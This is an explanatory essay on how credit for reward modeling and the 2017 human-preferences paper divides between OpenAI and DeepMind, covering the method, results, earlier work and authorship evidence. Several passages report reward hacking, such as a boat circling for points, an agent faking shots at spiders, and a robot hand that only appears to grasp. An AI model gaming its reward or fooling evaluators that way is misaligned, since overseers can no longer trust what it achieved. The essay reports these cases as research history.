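# DeepMind's share of credit for learning from human preferences and reward modeling

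## What is reward modeling, and who are the two labs?

Reward modeling is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down a rule for good performance. People judge samples of the system's behavior, a neural network learns to predict their judgments, and the system is then trained to behave in ways the network predicts people will rate highly. The method is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT and its rival Anthropic used to make Claude.

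The version of reward modeling that works with modern neural networks dates from June 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained AI systems to play games and control simulated robots using only people's choices between short video clips. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI in San Francisco and three at DeepMind in London. OpenAI later applied the method to language models and used it to build ChatGPT, which makes DeepMind's part easy to overlook. How much credit DeepMind can claim depends partly on who did the work and partly on what would have happened without DeepMind.

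### Rewards, and how they go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical score. A rule called the reward function produces the score. The agent's policy, usually a neural network in modern systems, is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training adjusts that network so that actions leading to high total scores become more likely, and the score is the agent's only information about what its designers want.

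For chess or Go, the goal is easy to write in code. A few lines can check who won, and the agent can play millions of games against that check. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety research, told Robert Wiblin in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) that most of what people do in real life is different. His examples were holding a conversation and being a personal assistant, who should make your life easier without passing your private information to your boss. A programmer who tried to write all of that down would need a very long time and would probably make an error, while a short version would leave out most of the goal.

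The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Amodei. The lab had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for getting around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go along with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timed to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, even though its boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

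Researchers call this reward hacking, which is behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designer never intended. It would be easy to patch CoastRunners after watching the boat go in circles, but the problem is hard to foresee. Amodei told Wiblin that a small change in the reward can produce a big change in behavior, and that a designer can look at a reward function and be confident but wrong about what it means.

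Clark and Amodei suggested that an agent could copy human players, since nearly all of them try to finish the race. They also suggested that people could evaluate the agent's play, and they thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

An agent that merely imitates people gives up good surprises along with bad ones, as Jan Leike of DeepMind explained in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He compared the boat with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which, in Leike's telling, turned the game around. No person would have done what either system did, but only AlphaGo's move served the goal. Leike wanted a way to convey the goal while leaving the agent free to choose how to reach it.

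### A reward learned from people

People can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip even if they could never do one themselves. Leike's case for reward modeling relies on behavior being easier to judge than to perform. Writing a rule that rewards a backflip is harder than recognizing one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a reward function based on the robot's rotation, height and velocity that took two hours to write. It worked, but the paper calls the resulting flip a lot less elegant than the one trained from human feedback.

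With human feedback, the robot starts by moving at random. Every so often, a person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. This choice is called a preference comparison. A separate network, the reward model (Christiano and colleagues call it a reward predictor), learns to give higher scores to the kind of clip people pick. Meanwhile, the policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score instead of a hand-written reward. As the robot improves, the person compares better attempts, and the reward model learns finer differences between them.

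Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot accumulated around 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model did the scoring, so nobody had to watch all 70 hours. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in *Learning through human feedback* that a person has to review around 0.1 percent of an agent's behavior.

A learned reward can go wrong too. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike described an agent playing the Atari game Hero, where shooting spiders earns points. The agent would stand close to a spider, start to fire, and turn so that the shot went the other way. The reward model gave it a reward as if the shot were about to hit, and because the spider survived, the agent could repeat the trick. Leike's remedy was to have people keep giving feedback throughout training so that they could spot the trick and mark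 it down.

For a language model, people compare two pieces of text instead of two clips. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers fit a reward model to comparisons from many paid workers until it can rate any piece of text, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write text that the reward model rates highly. The reward model is trained first, rather than alongside the policy as it was for the robot.

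### The two labs in 2016 and 2017

DeepMind was the older lab. Google bought it in January 2014 for between $400 million and $500 million, according to press reports cited in AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Shane Legg, one of its founders, had worried about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do the kinds of mental work people can) since well before the company existed, but he had great difficulty finding anyone to work on it. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that the first hire, around 2013, had already published on AGI safety but agreed to work on it only part-time, because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career.

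By 2016 DeepMind was doing more work on AI safety. In June the University of Oxford announced research by DeepMind's Laurent Orseau and Oxford's Stuart Armstrong on how people could interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. The same year Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Victoria Krakovna, Leike and Pedro Ortega into its AI safety group, though it could not find out when the group had formed. Leike had written his doctorate on a purely theoretical model of AGI. By then his website listed among his research questions "How do we design or learn a good objective function?", which is roughly the problem the 2017 paper addresses. The team was still short of people in March 2018, when Leike appealed for recruits with machine learning doctorates in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment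 researcher*.

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Amodei joined from Google around July 2016. A year later he counted about 55 staff and a safety team of two, himself and Paul Christiano, with another researcher due in a few weeks. He told Wiblin that most colleagues thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. He offered the 2017 paper partly as an answer to those doubts.

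Amodei considered the two labs much alike in their focus on reinforcement learning and their concern for safety. In March 2017 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years, after OpenAI had first approached it about money for safety research (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It was looking for leading labs outside academia and government that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, and it judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best fits. That judgment relied heavily on its technical advisors, who included Amodei and Christiano, so it was hardly independent.

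People at both labs also had a text in common, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016). It set out five research problems about accidents, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. For scalable oversight, meaning supervision when people can't check the real goal very often, the paper proposed training a model to predict the reward from a limited number of reward signals. It suggested trying this on simple control tasks and then on Atari games. The next step might be something like robot locomotion, with a human supplying the rewards directly if the learning proved efficient enough.

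This comes close to a plan for the 2017 paper. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented the earlier paper as a collaboration among Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its Google authors worked at Google Brain, a different group from DeepMind. Nobody from DeepMind was an author, although the acknowledgments thank Legg and Orseau for detailed feedback. Within about a year, two of the authors, Amodei and Christiano, made up OpenAI's safety team. So researchers on the future OpenAI side had published the general idea before the joint project appeared. That weakens any claim that the idea began at DeepMind, but it is much less relevant to who made the idea work.

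### Timeline, 2015 to 2022

- December 2015: OpenAI launches as a nonprofit.
- June 2016: Amodei, Olah and colleagues publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
- December 2016: OpenAI publishes the boat-race example.
- June 2017: researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind release the 2017 paper, and each lab announces it on its own website.
- 2018: a second joint paper combines preference comparisons with human demonstrations in Atari games.
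- November 2018: DeepMind sets out its research agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).
- 2019: OpenAI researchers apply the method to language models, with people choosing among four pieces of text.
- 2020: OpenAI researchers use it to train a model that summarizes text.
- 2021: Leike becomes head of alignment at OpenAI.
- 2022: OpenAI trains models to follow instructions in general. DeepMind uses human feedback to train one model to be less harmful and another to be more accurate.
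- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

Leike's move from DeepMind to OpenAI makes credit harder to divide between the labs. He had spent four years at DeepMind working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023).

### Three meanings of credit

Authorship credit goes to whoever did the work, regardless of what would have happened without them. Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contributor. A contributor's Shapley share is the average amount they add to the result, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

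Two people carrying a piano upstairs show how counterfactual credit, Shapley share and authorship credit differ. If the job needs both of them, the piano stays downstairs without either one, so each has counterfactual credit for the entire job, and the credits add up to 200 percent. If either could have managed alone, each one's counterfactual credit drops to zero, even though they carried the piano up together. The Shapley share is one half in both cases. Authorship credit doesn't change either, since the two of them did the same lifting.

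Legg found counterfactual credit hard to judge when Patel asked him where AI would be without DeepMind. He guessed that the company had sped up progress a bit and that much of it would have happened before long anyway, because researchers about to publish a good idea often find that somebody else has nearly the same result. If learning from human comparisons was such an idea, DeepMind's counterfactual credit for it could be small even though three of its researchers did a good part of the work.

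## How did the 2017 paper work, and what was new in it?

Christiano and colleagues wrote that other researchers had already explored the basic approach of learning from human comparisons. They described their main contribution as scaling it up to deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks do the learning, and to much harder tasks than anyone had taught from human feedback before. Whether that claim is right depends on how the system worked, how well it performed, and which of its parts had already been published.

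### Three processes at once

The loop that trained the backflip runs three processes at the same time: the agent practices, a person compares clips, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. No process waits for another, so the agent keeps practicing while the person decides.

The team used two published reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots, with settings that already worked on ordinary tasks. Both are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to favor actions that scored well, and the team chose them because they cope with a reward that keeps changing. The team changed only one setting, to make the robots explore more, because a policy that keeps repeating the same actions may never try the ones that a changed reward favors.

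People compared pairs of clips, each about a second and a half long. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie, or "can't tell", in which case the system discarded the pair. Most of them were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, and they took three to five seconds to answer on average. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen". For Atari, they first played the game themselves for five minutes. They were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so an agent got no credit for having more lives left.

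Christiano and colleagues tried to keep the agent from learning the goal by other means. Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so the researchers removed those endings. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen, because a network could otherwise learn to read it.

### From choices to a reward

A comparison reveals only which of two clips a person likes better, while reinforcement learning needs a number at every step. The 2017 paper gets from one to the other by treating the reward as a hidden quantity that explains people's choices. The reward model scores each step of a clip, and the scores add up to a total, R(A) for clip A and R(B) for clip B. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then:

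P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The gap between the two clips' totals gives an estimate of which clip the person will choose, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

Suppose each clip has four steps (the robot clips had 15 to 60). The reward model scores the steps of clip A at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, for a total of 2.0. It scores the steps of clip B at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 1.0. The formula then gives a chance of about 73 percent that the person picks A.

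Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. The measure is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −(μ(A) × ln P(A) + μ(B) × ln P(B))

Here μ is 1 for the clip the person chose and 0 for the other, or one half each for a tie. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A, as the model predicted, 1.31 if they pick B, and 0.81 if they call it a tie.

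When the person unexpectedly picks B, training pushes the scores in clip A down and those in clip B up, almost three times as hard as it would have pushed them the other way if the person had picked A. Every step in a clip gets the same push, because the person doesn't say which moment decided the choice. The reward model can learn which moments matter only over many comparisons, as some kinds of moments keep appearing in the clips people choose.

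The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total scores. If the clips are equally long, adding 5 to every step's score doesn't change that difference, so the comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. The team therefore rescaled the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before using it to train the policy.

People also sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, if A's total is 10 points higher than B's, the chance of someone choosing B is about 1 in 22,000. A single mistake would then produce a loss of 10, and training would change the reward model sharply to fit it. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so the predicted chance of either answer never drops below 5 percent, and the same mistake produces a loss of about 3.

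### Three reward models and the choice of questions

The reward model described earlier is an ensemble of three models. Each trains on a separate random resample of the comparisons, and the system averages their rescaled scores. To keep the models from memorizing the data, the team held back a little over a third of the comparisons for each one as a check, and adjusted the regularization on the network's weights so that the loss on the held-back comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

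The ensemble also helps choose which pairs of clips the person compares. The system draws about ten times as many pairs as it needs, has all three models predict the person's choice for each, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions differ most. The reasoning is that an answer should be most useful where the models are uncertain. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

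The researchers collected comparisons at a higher rate early in training. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the rate tapered off from there. For Atari, the first 500 comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the reward model trained on them before the agent started learning, because an agent trained with an untrained reward model might learn behavior that later training could not undo. After that, the system kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that the reward model would reflect the agent's current behavior.

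### How well it worked

The main experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, so the researchers could measure how well each agent did. They compared agents trained on human choices with agents trained on the real reward, and with agents trained on "synthetic" choices made by a program that always picked the clip with the higher real reward. The agents trained on choices never saw the reward itself.

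On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary training on the real reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as program-generated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, people did clearly better than the program. They had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. The real reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

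With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests this is because the learned reward also gives credit for behavior that usually comes just before success, which makes the task easier to learn. The conference version adds that small differences in reward scale might also explain the result.

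These robot results are weaker evidence than they look. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight tasks because time was short. The real rewards were simple formulas, at most quadratic in quantities such as position and speed. Christiano and colleagues point out that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks.

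Atari was a harder test of a neural reward model, because it had to work from the screen image. Here people made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games. Results varied a lot:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched ordinary training or came close.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic comparisons eventually got near the level of ordinary training, but more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout the agents improved substantially without ever catching up.

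In most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on synthetic answers or slightly worse, often matching agents trained on 40 percent fewer synthetic answers. The clear failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds from that game are hard to understand.

In Enduro, a racing game, however, the agent trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the real score with A3C, the algorithm that A2C is a version of. It was about as good as agents trained with DQN, an older method. An agent that steers at random hardly ever passes another car, so ordinary training rarely gets a reward to learn from, whereas people gave credit for any progress toward passing.

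The method was mainly intended for tasks without a reward function. Besides the backflip, the team used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg. They used about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to keep level with the other cars instead of passing them, though the agent still had trouble when the background changed. Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback themselves in all three cases, so the evidence that people with no training in AI can teach these systems comes only from the standard tasks.

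The experiments were cheap. An Atari run cost roughly $25 in computing for about a day on a rented machine, and 5,000 comparisons cost $36 in labor for about five hours at the US minimum wage. Since labor now cost about as much as computing, the team saw little to gain from reducing the amount of feedback much further.

### What happened when parts were missing

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using synthetic choices throughout. The most important result came from collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

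A reward model trained only on early clips has learned from the behavior of an unskilled agent. As the policy improves, it reaches situations those clips didn't cover, where the reward model captures only part of the goal. Further training then optimizes the policy heavily for that part. Leike's remedy for the Hero agent that only appeared to shoot spiders was to continue giving feedback, and the Pong result is good evidence for this remedy. The result also suggests that the ongoing loop between person, reward model and policy does more than save time.

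The team also found that, in the robot tasks, showing people single moments instead of clips would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while to understand even a short clip, and beyond that their time grew with its length. The team chose the shortest length at which this initial delay no longer dominated the time people spent.

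The team asked people to compare clips rather than give them numerical scores, mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently. When a program supplied perfect answers of both kinds, comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the reward varies a great deal, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

### Who had done this before

Researchers were training models of human approval at least eight years before the 2017 paper. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) presented TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent live and presses one key for good behavior and another for bad. The agent learns to predict these signals for any action in any situation and takes the action with the highest prediction, so it can continue after the trainer leaves.

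TAMER did well with ordinary people as trainers, at least a quarter of whom could not program on each task. In Tetris, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when the other methods Knox and Stone looked at had learned little or nothing. The best of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. TAMER used a simple linear model, which predicts with a weighted sum of features. Knox and Stone mentioned that a multi-layer neural network would also be suitable, so the idea of using one was published before the 2017 paper.

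TAMER differs from the 2017 system mainly in what the agent does with the prediction. Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the agent seeks only immediate approval and leaves the planning to the person. That makes learning fast, but the trainer has to be present for the behavior that needs correcting and know whether each move is good. Christiano and colleagues noted that people had applied TAMER only where an agent can learn the desired behavior orders of magnitude faster than in their own tasks. Knox, Setapen and Stone had also already used a name close to RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, about a toy task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley.

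Learning from choices between options has a separate history. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh inferred a person's preferences from their choices among items, and picked each question to find the best item in few tries. The method's uses, such as finding settings that made a computer-generated image look right, did not involve learning how to act.

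Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, at a French public research group near Paris, brought comparisons into robot learning. They were interested in swarms of small robots, where the designer knows what the swarm should do but cannot say what reward each robot should get. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour and colleagues had a robot demonstrate a behavior and an expert rank it against earlier ones. An algorithm then estimated from the rankings how good any behavior was, and the robot trained against that estimate before demonstrating again. They tested this on one robot finding its way through a maze and on two robots that had to move in step. The 2017 paper uses the same loop, with the addition of neural networks and short clips, and states that it follows the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues' next two papers.

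The first of those, *APRIL* (2012), added a way to choose the demonstration whose ranking would help most. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tested it on the car in the valley and on a simulated problem of setting doses for cancer treatment. It needed about 15 rankings to match a method that starts from an expert's own demonstration. A program simulated the expert in both tests. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour and colleagues also worked with a real robot, the small e-puck.

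Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, then accounted for the user's mistakes. In their model, a person can misrank two behaviors that are close in quality but never two that are far apart. The 2017 paper's flat 10 percent also allows for mistakes when the gap is large. They found that if the system underrated a simulated user's competence, it learned more slowly and showed less useful demonstrations, and the user then made more mistakes. The method balanced a pole on a cart after two rankings on average and kept a bicycle upright after 15. A 58-centimeter humanoid robot learned to reach a simple target pose in 10 rankings, or 24 in a version with more possible states.

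These methods stayed small because of how they represented behavior. *APRIL* describes a run by the share of time the robot spends in each of a set of sensor states, and values it with a weighted sum. This lets it learn from 15 rankings but discards the order of events, which is most of what defines a backflip. The expert also has to watch and judge whole runs. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time, because each of their comparisons took only seconds.

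The 2017 paper is slightly unfair to the earlier work in describing its features as hand-coded. That description fits the pole-balancing test of 2014, but *APRIL* built its features automatically by grouping the robot's sensor readings. Akrour and colleagues had also seen the problem with whole runs. They wrote in 2012 that an expert might like or dislike a run because of some fragment of it, and proposed learning preferences over fragments as future work.

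By then Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli were already using fragments. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), they showed an expert two short clips that began from the same situation and asked which was better. Their system also chose questions by disagreement, drawing two policies that fit the answers so far and asking about a situation in which the two behaved differently. On the task with the car in the valley, the better of their two selection methods did as well with 50 questions as random selection did with more than 500.

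Wilson and colleagues, however, tried to infer the expert's target policy directly rather than learning a reward. They assumed that the expert has such a policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like it. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as one of two main approaches; the other is to learn a measure of quality first and then optimize it. It warns that the direct approach can need a lot of data. The direct approach also rules out the kind of surprise that Leike valued in Move 37, since the best possible outcome is a copy of what the expert had in mind.

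The system also had practical limits. Its policies had at most 100 adjustable numbers, all four tasks were small standard problems, and a program played the expert in every test. The system also had to be able to start the simulator from any situation it chose. Most random arrangements of an Atari screen could never come up in play, so Christiano and colleagues took clips from wherever the agent happened to be. That made the comparisons harder to interpret and meant the contractors had to ignore how each clip began.

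### What was left to share

The 2017 paper's claim of greater scale is justified. Before 2017, the most similar methods handled tasks with about four changing variables, and often a program made the judgments. The joint team handled simulated bodies with dozens of variables, and games that the agent saw only as images, using thousands of quick choices made by hired people. The team also learned what such a system needs in practice, most importantly feedback that continues while the agent learns.

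It is less clear how much of the advance came from the team's own changes, because the team did not run any of the earlier methods on its tasks. Some of the advance came from progress elsewhere. TRPO dates from 2015 and A3C from 2016, so Akrour's and Wilson's groups had no comparable algorithms in 2012. Any lab with strong deep reinforcement learning could have built on their papers in 2016 and tried the same thing, and the team described its 2017 paper as part of a recent trend of scaling up reward learning.

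OpenAI and DeepMind therefore share credit for the first convincing demonstration that an existing idea worked with modern neural networks, and for the engineering that made it work. This gives them a solid claim to authorship credit but a weaker claim to counterfactual credit, because the idea was public, the tools were new and widely available, and other groups published similar work from 2017 on.

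## What did each lab's researchers contribute to the 2017 paper?

The 2017 paper has three authors from each lab, so counting names splits the credit equally. But that gives the same credit to someone who worked on the project every day and someone who came to a few meetings. The authors have said little in public about how they split the work, so any finer division has to rest on the order of their names, a few details in the appendices, the two labs' announcements, and remarks that Christiano, Leike and Amodei made in interviews and posts.

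### The author list

The paper's six authors, in order, are Christiano, Leike, Brown, Martic, Legg and Amodei. Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Leike, Martic and Legg at DeepMind. Only Tom Brown's lab is unclear at first sight. The preprint of June 2017 gives a personal email address for him and no employer. Christiano and colleagues list him under Google Brain in the version for that year's NIPS conference, with a footnote that he did the work while at OpenAI. Anyone who missed the footnote would count four authors from Google's companies and two from OpenAI. But people at both labs counted him as OpenAI's. Leike and colleagues put him there in DeepMind's announcement, and Amodei told Wiblin that summer that the authors were Christiano, himself, "Tom Brown here" and three people at DeepMind.

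Machine learning researchers usually list the person who did most of the work first and the senior person who supervised it last. By that convention, Christiano led the project and Amodei supervised it, which fits Christiano's later description of Amodei as his manager at the time. OpenAI then has the two most prominent places, and DeepMind has the next, that of second author, who has normally done a large part of the work.

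The author order doesn't show how large that part was. Christiano and colleagues don't explain how they chose the order, and no footnote marks equal contributors. The paper has no statement of individual contributions, even in its appendices. In the acknowledgments, Christiano and colleagues thank both labs for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration" and nine people for reading drafts, including Orseau, Ortega and Krakovna of DeepMind and Jack Clark of OpenAI.

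### Signs of who did the work

The appendices include the instructions for the contractors who compared clips, which contain the only direct evidence of who did a particular job. Contractors were shown pairs of clips on a web page, and if the server had none for more than a couple of minutes, they were to "ping @tom on slack". Brown is the only Tom among the authors, so he probably ran the day-to-day collection of human feedback.

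That was a substantial job, since the main experiments needed about 43,000 human answers: 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games and 700 for each of the six robot tasks that contractors handled. The answers also had to arrive at roughly the right times, because the agents kept training while people answered. Christiano and colleagues attribute some of the gap between human and synthetic feedback on Atari to uneven labeling by contractors, and suggest improving the system for outsourcing labels. Amodei described OpenAI's safety team as just himself and Christiano, so Brown apparently came to the project from elsewhere in the lab.

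Other details also point to OpenAI, though less strongly. OpenAI's announcement describes an experiment that is not in the paper, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. OpenAI's staff probably ran this experiment, since DeepMind's announcement doesn't mention it. OpenAI's announcement also includes the backflip reward that took two hours to write, as code for OpenAI's own software.

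The paper's cost estimate for Atari is a further hint. The team used a virtual machine priced at about $700 a month on Google's public cloud, and renting by the month makes more sense for an outside lab than for a company Google owned. This is weak evidence, because the authors may have quoted a public price so readers could judge the cost.

Clues of this kind are harder to find for DeepMind. When Leike and colleagues discuss what went wrong, they focus on the endless Pong rallies. Leike explained the same kind of failure in detail to Wiblin and Harris, and thought a check for unfamiliar situations, which the team had not tried, might help. He clearly knew this part of the work well, but anyone on a joint team might have, so his knowledge doesn't show that DeepMind ran those experiments.

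Leike also told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind's research engineers worked with researchers on implementation, which left the researchers more time for conceptual questions. He could therefore have led DeepMind's part of the project without writing much of its code. These accounts don't show who wrote the training code, or which lab ran which of the robot and Atari experiments. The authors also don't identify which of them judged the backflip clips, or which one gave the feedback on two of the standard robot tasks.

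### The two announcements

DeepMind published its announcement on June 12, 2017, and OpenAI followed on June 13. In DeepMind's post, Leike, Martic and Legg present the paper as the first results of a collaboration with OpenAI on technical safety research. They link to OpenAI's post and list all six authors at the end, grouped by lab.

Amodei and Christiano wrote OpenAI's post with Alex Ray, who is not an author of the paper. They begin by saying "we've developed an algorithm" in collaboration with DeepMind's safety team. Near the end, they name Leike, Martic and Legg, and call the post representative of the work of OpenAI's safety team. They don't mention Brown, even though he is the only person whose specific job on the project can be identified.

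Each lab's use of "our" is poor evidence about who did the work. OpenAI's wording, taken alone, makes DeepMind sound like a helper, but DeepMind's researchers also write "our system" and "our paper", as people generally do on their employer's website.

The announcements are better evidence that both labs regarded the project as a joint one. They appeared years before the method had any commercial importance, when neither lab had much to gain by exaggerating its part. Their agreement about the collaboration also counts for more because the labs seem to have written them separately, judging by how differently they describe the results. Leike, Martic and Legg admit that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout, while the OpenAI post mentions no such failures and emphasizes strong and sometimes superhuman performance in many of the environments.

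In its 2017 article *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, The Register credits researchers from both labs in the first sentence but interviews only one of them, Amodei.

### How the project began

Christiano gives the fullest account of the project's origins in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He writes that he first posted about the topic in 2015. He already believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into difficulties, and perhaps fail completely, because people find consequences hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well for a long time and then cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it.

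Christiano wanted to work on methods that might overcome those difficulties. One was iterated amplification, his proposal to train a model on the judgments of a person helped by copies of the model. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to weren't interested. They thought training an AI system on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, so the deeper problems would never come up. Christiano also needed the basic method to work before he could build anything more advanced, because all of his preferred methods learn from expensive feedback too.

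So when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he saw the basic method as a project worth doing. He considered using only synthetic feedback to show that a system could learn from a practical number of answers, but Amodei convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling.

This is one person's memory of events six years earlier, but there are good reasons to believe it. Christiano credits someone else with an important decision. The paper includes the synthetic feedback he first had in mind, as a comparison for the human results. It also compares the cost of five hours of labor with that of a day's computing, as one would expect from an author answering people who thought human feedback cost too much.

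Amodei's advice mattered because, with synthetic answers alone, the paper would have had the same weakness as the 2012 experiments by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in which a program simulated the expert. The paper would not have shown that contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm could supply the answers.

If the project began when Christiano started at OpenAI, the team finished the paper in less than six months. That schedule helps explain a remark Leike made in 2023 to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. He said that when he started on the paper, he thought it more likely than not that they wouldn't get the method to work that well in the time they had. Christiano, too, found the project "surprisingly successful". Leike's remark is also evidence that he was involved before the results were in, and didn't join just to help write them up.

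DeepMind's best claim to more than a share of the work is that Jan Leike "prototyped" RLHF there. That word appears in MATS's *Jan Leike*, a mentor profile from a program that trains alignment researchers, and Leike also uses it about himself. If he meant that he built an early version before working with OpenAI, DeepMind could fairly claim to have started the work. If he meant that he built the first working version within the joint project, DeepMind could claim a large part of the engineering. Or he may have meant only that the 2017 system, which he helped build, was the prototype for the training of today's chatbots. This last meaning is the safest to assume because the author list alone supports it.

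It is possible but not very likely that DeepMind researchers built a prototype independently. Leike finished his doctorate in 2016, then spent about six months at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he joined DeepMind. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had gone to Oxford to do theoretical research and later decided that experiments were more valuable. He therefore had at most several months at DeepMind before Christiano started at OpenAI, which would have been enough time to try something small. In the same interview, though, he introduced the work as a paper "together with OpenAI" and did not mention an earlier version.

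Christiano's account doesn't rule out an earlier version either. He describes only his own involvement and leaves out DeepMind's part in the 2017 project. Such omissions are common in the authors' later remarks and prove little. For example, Amodei referred to "this recent paper that Paul and I wrote" in the same conversation with Wiblin in which he listed all six authors.

Other people's loose descriptions have also shifted credit away from DeepMind. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Patel credited Christiano with developing RLHF, and the heading for that section credits him with inventing it. Christiano replied that the method was very simple and a natural thing to try, but he didn't name anyone he had worked with. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Dario Amodei listed the original work on learning from human preferences among the things Anthropic's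 founders had done before, which is true, since he and Brown were both founders. But someone who heard only these conversations wouldn't learn that half of the paper's authors came from DeepMind.

It is also unclear who first suggested that the two labs work together, but both had reasons to. Amodei told Wiblin that his team spent a little of its time on how to get AI organizations to cooperate, and Leike, Martic and Legg wrote that safety research needed to be open and collaborative. Legg had already been in touch with Amodei and Christiano, having given them comments on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the collaboration had only just started, that follow-up work was under way, and that he hoped the labs would work more closely in future.

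### Tools and ideas from earlier work

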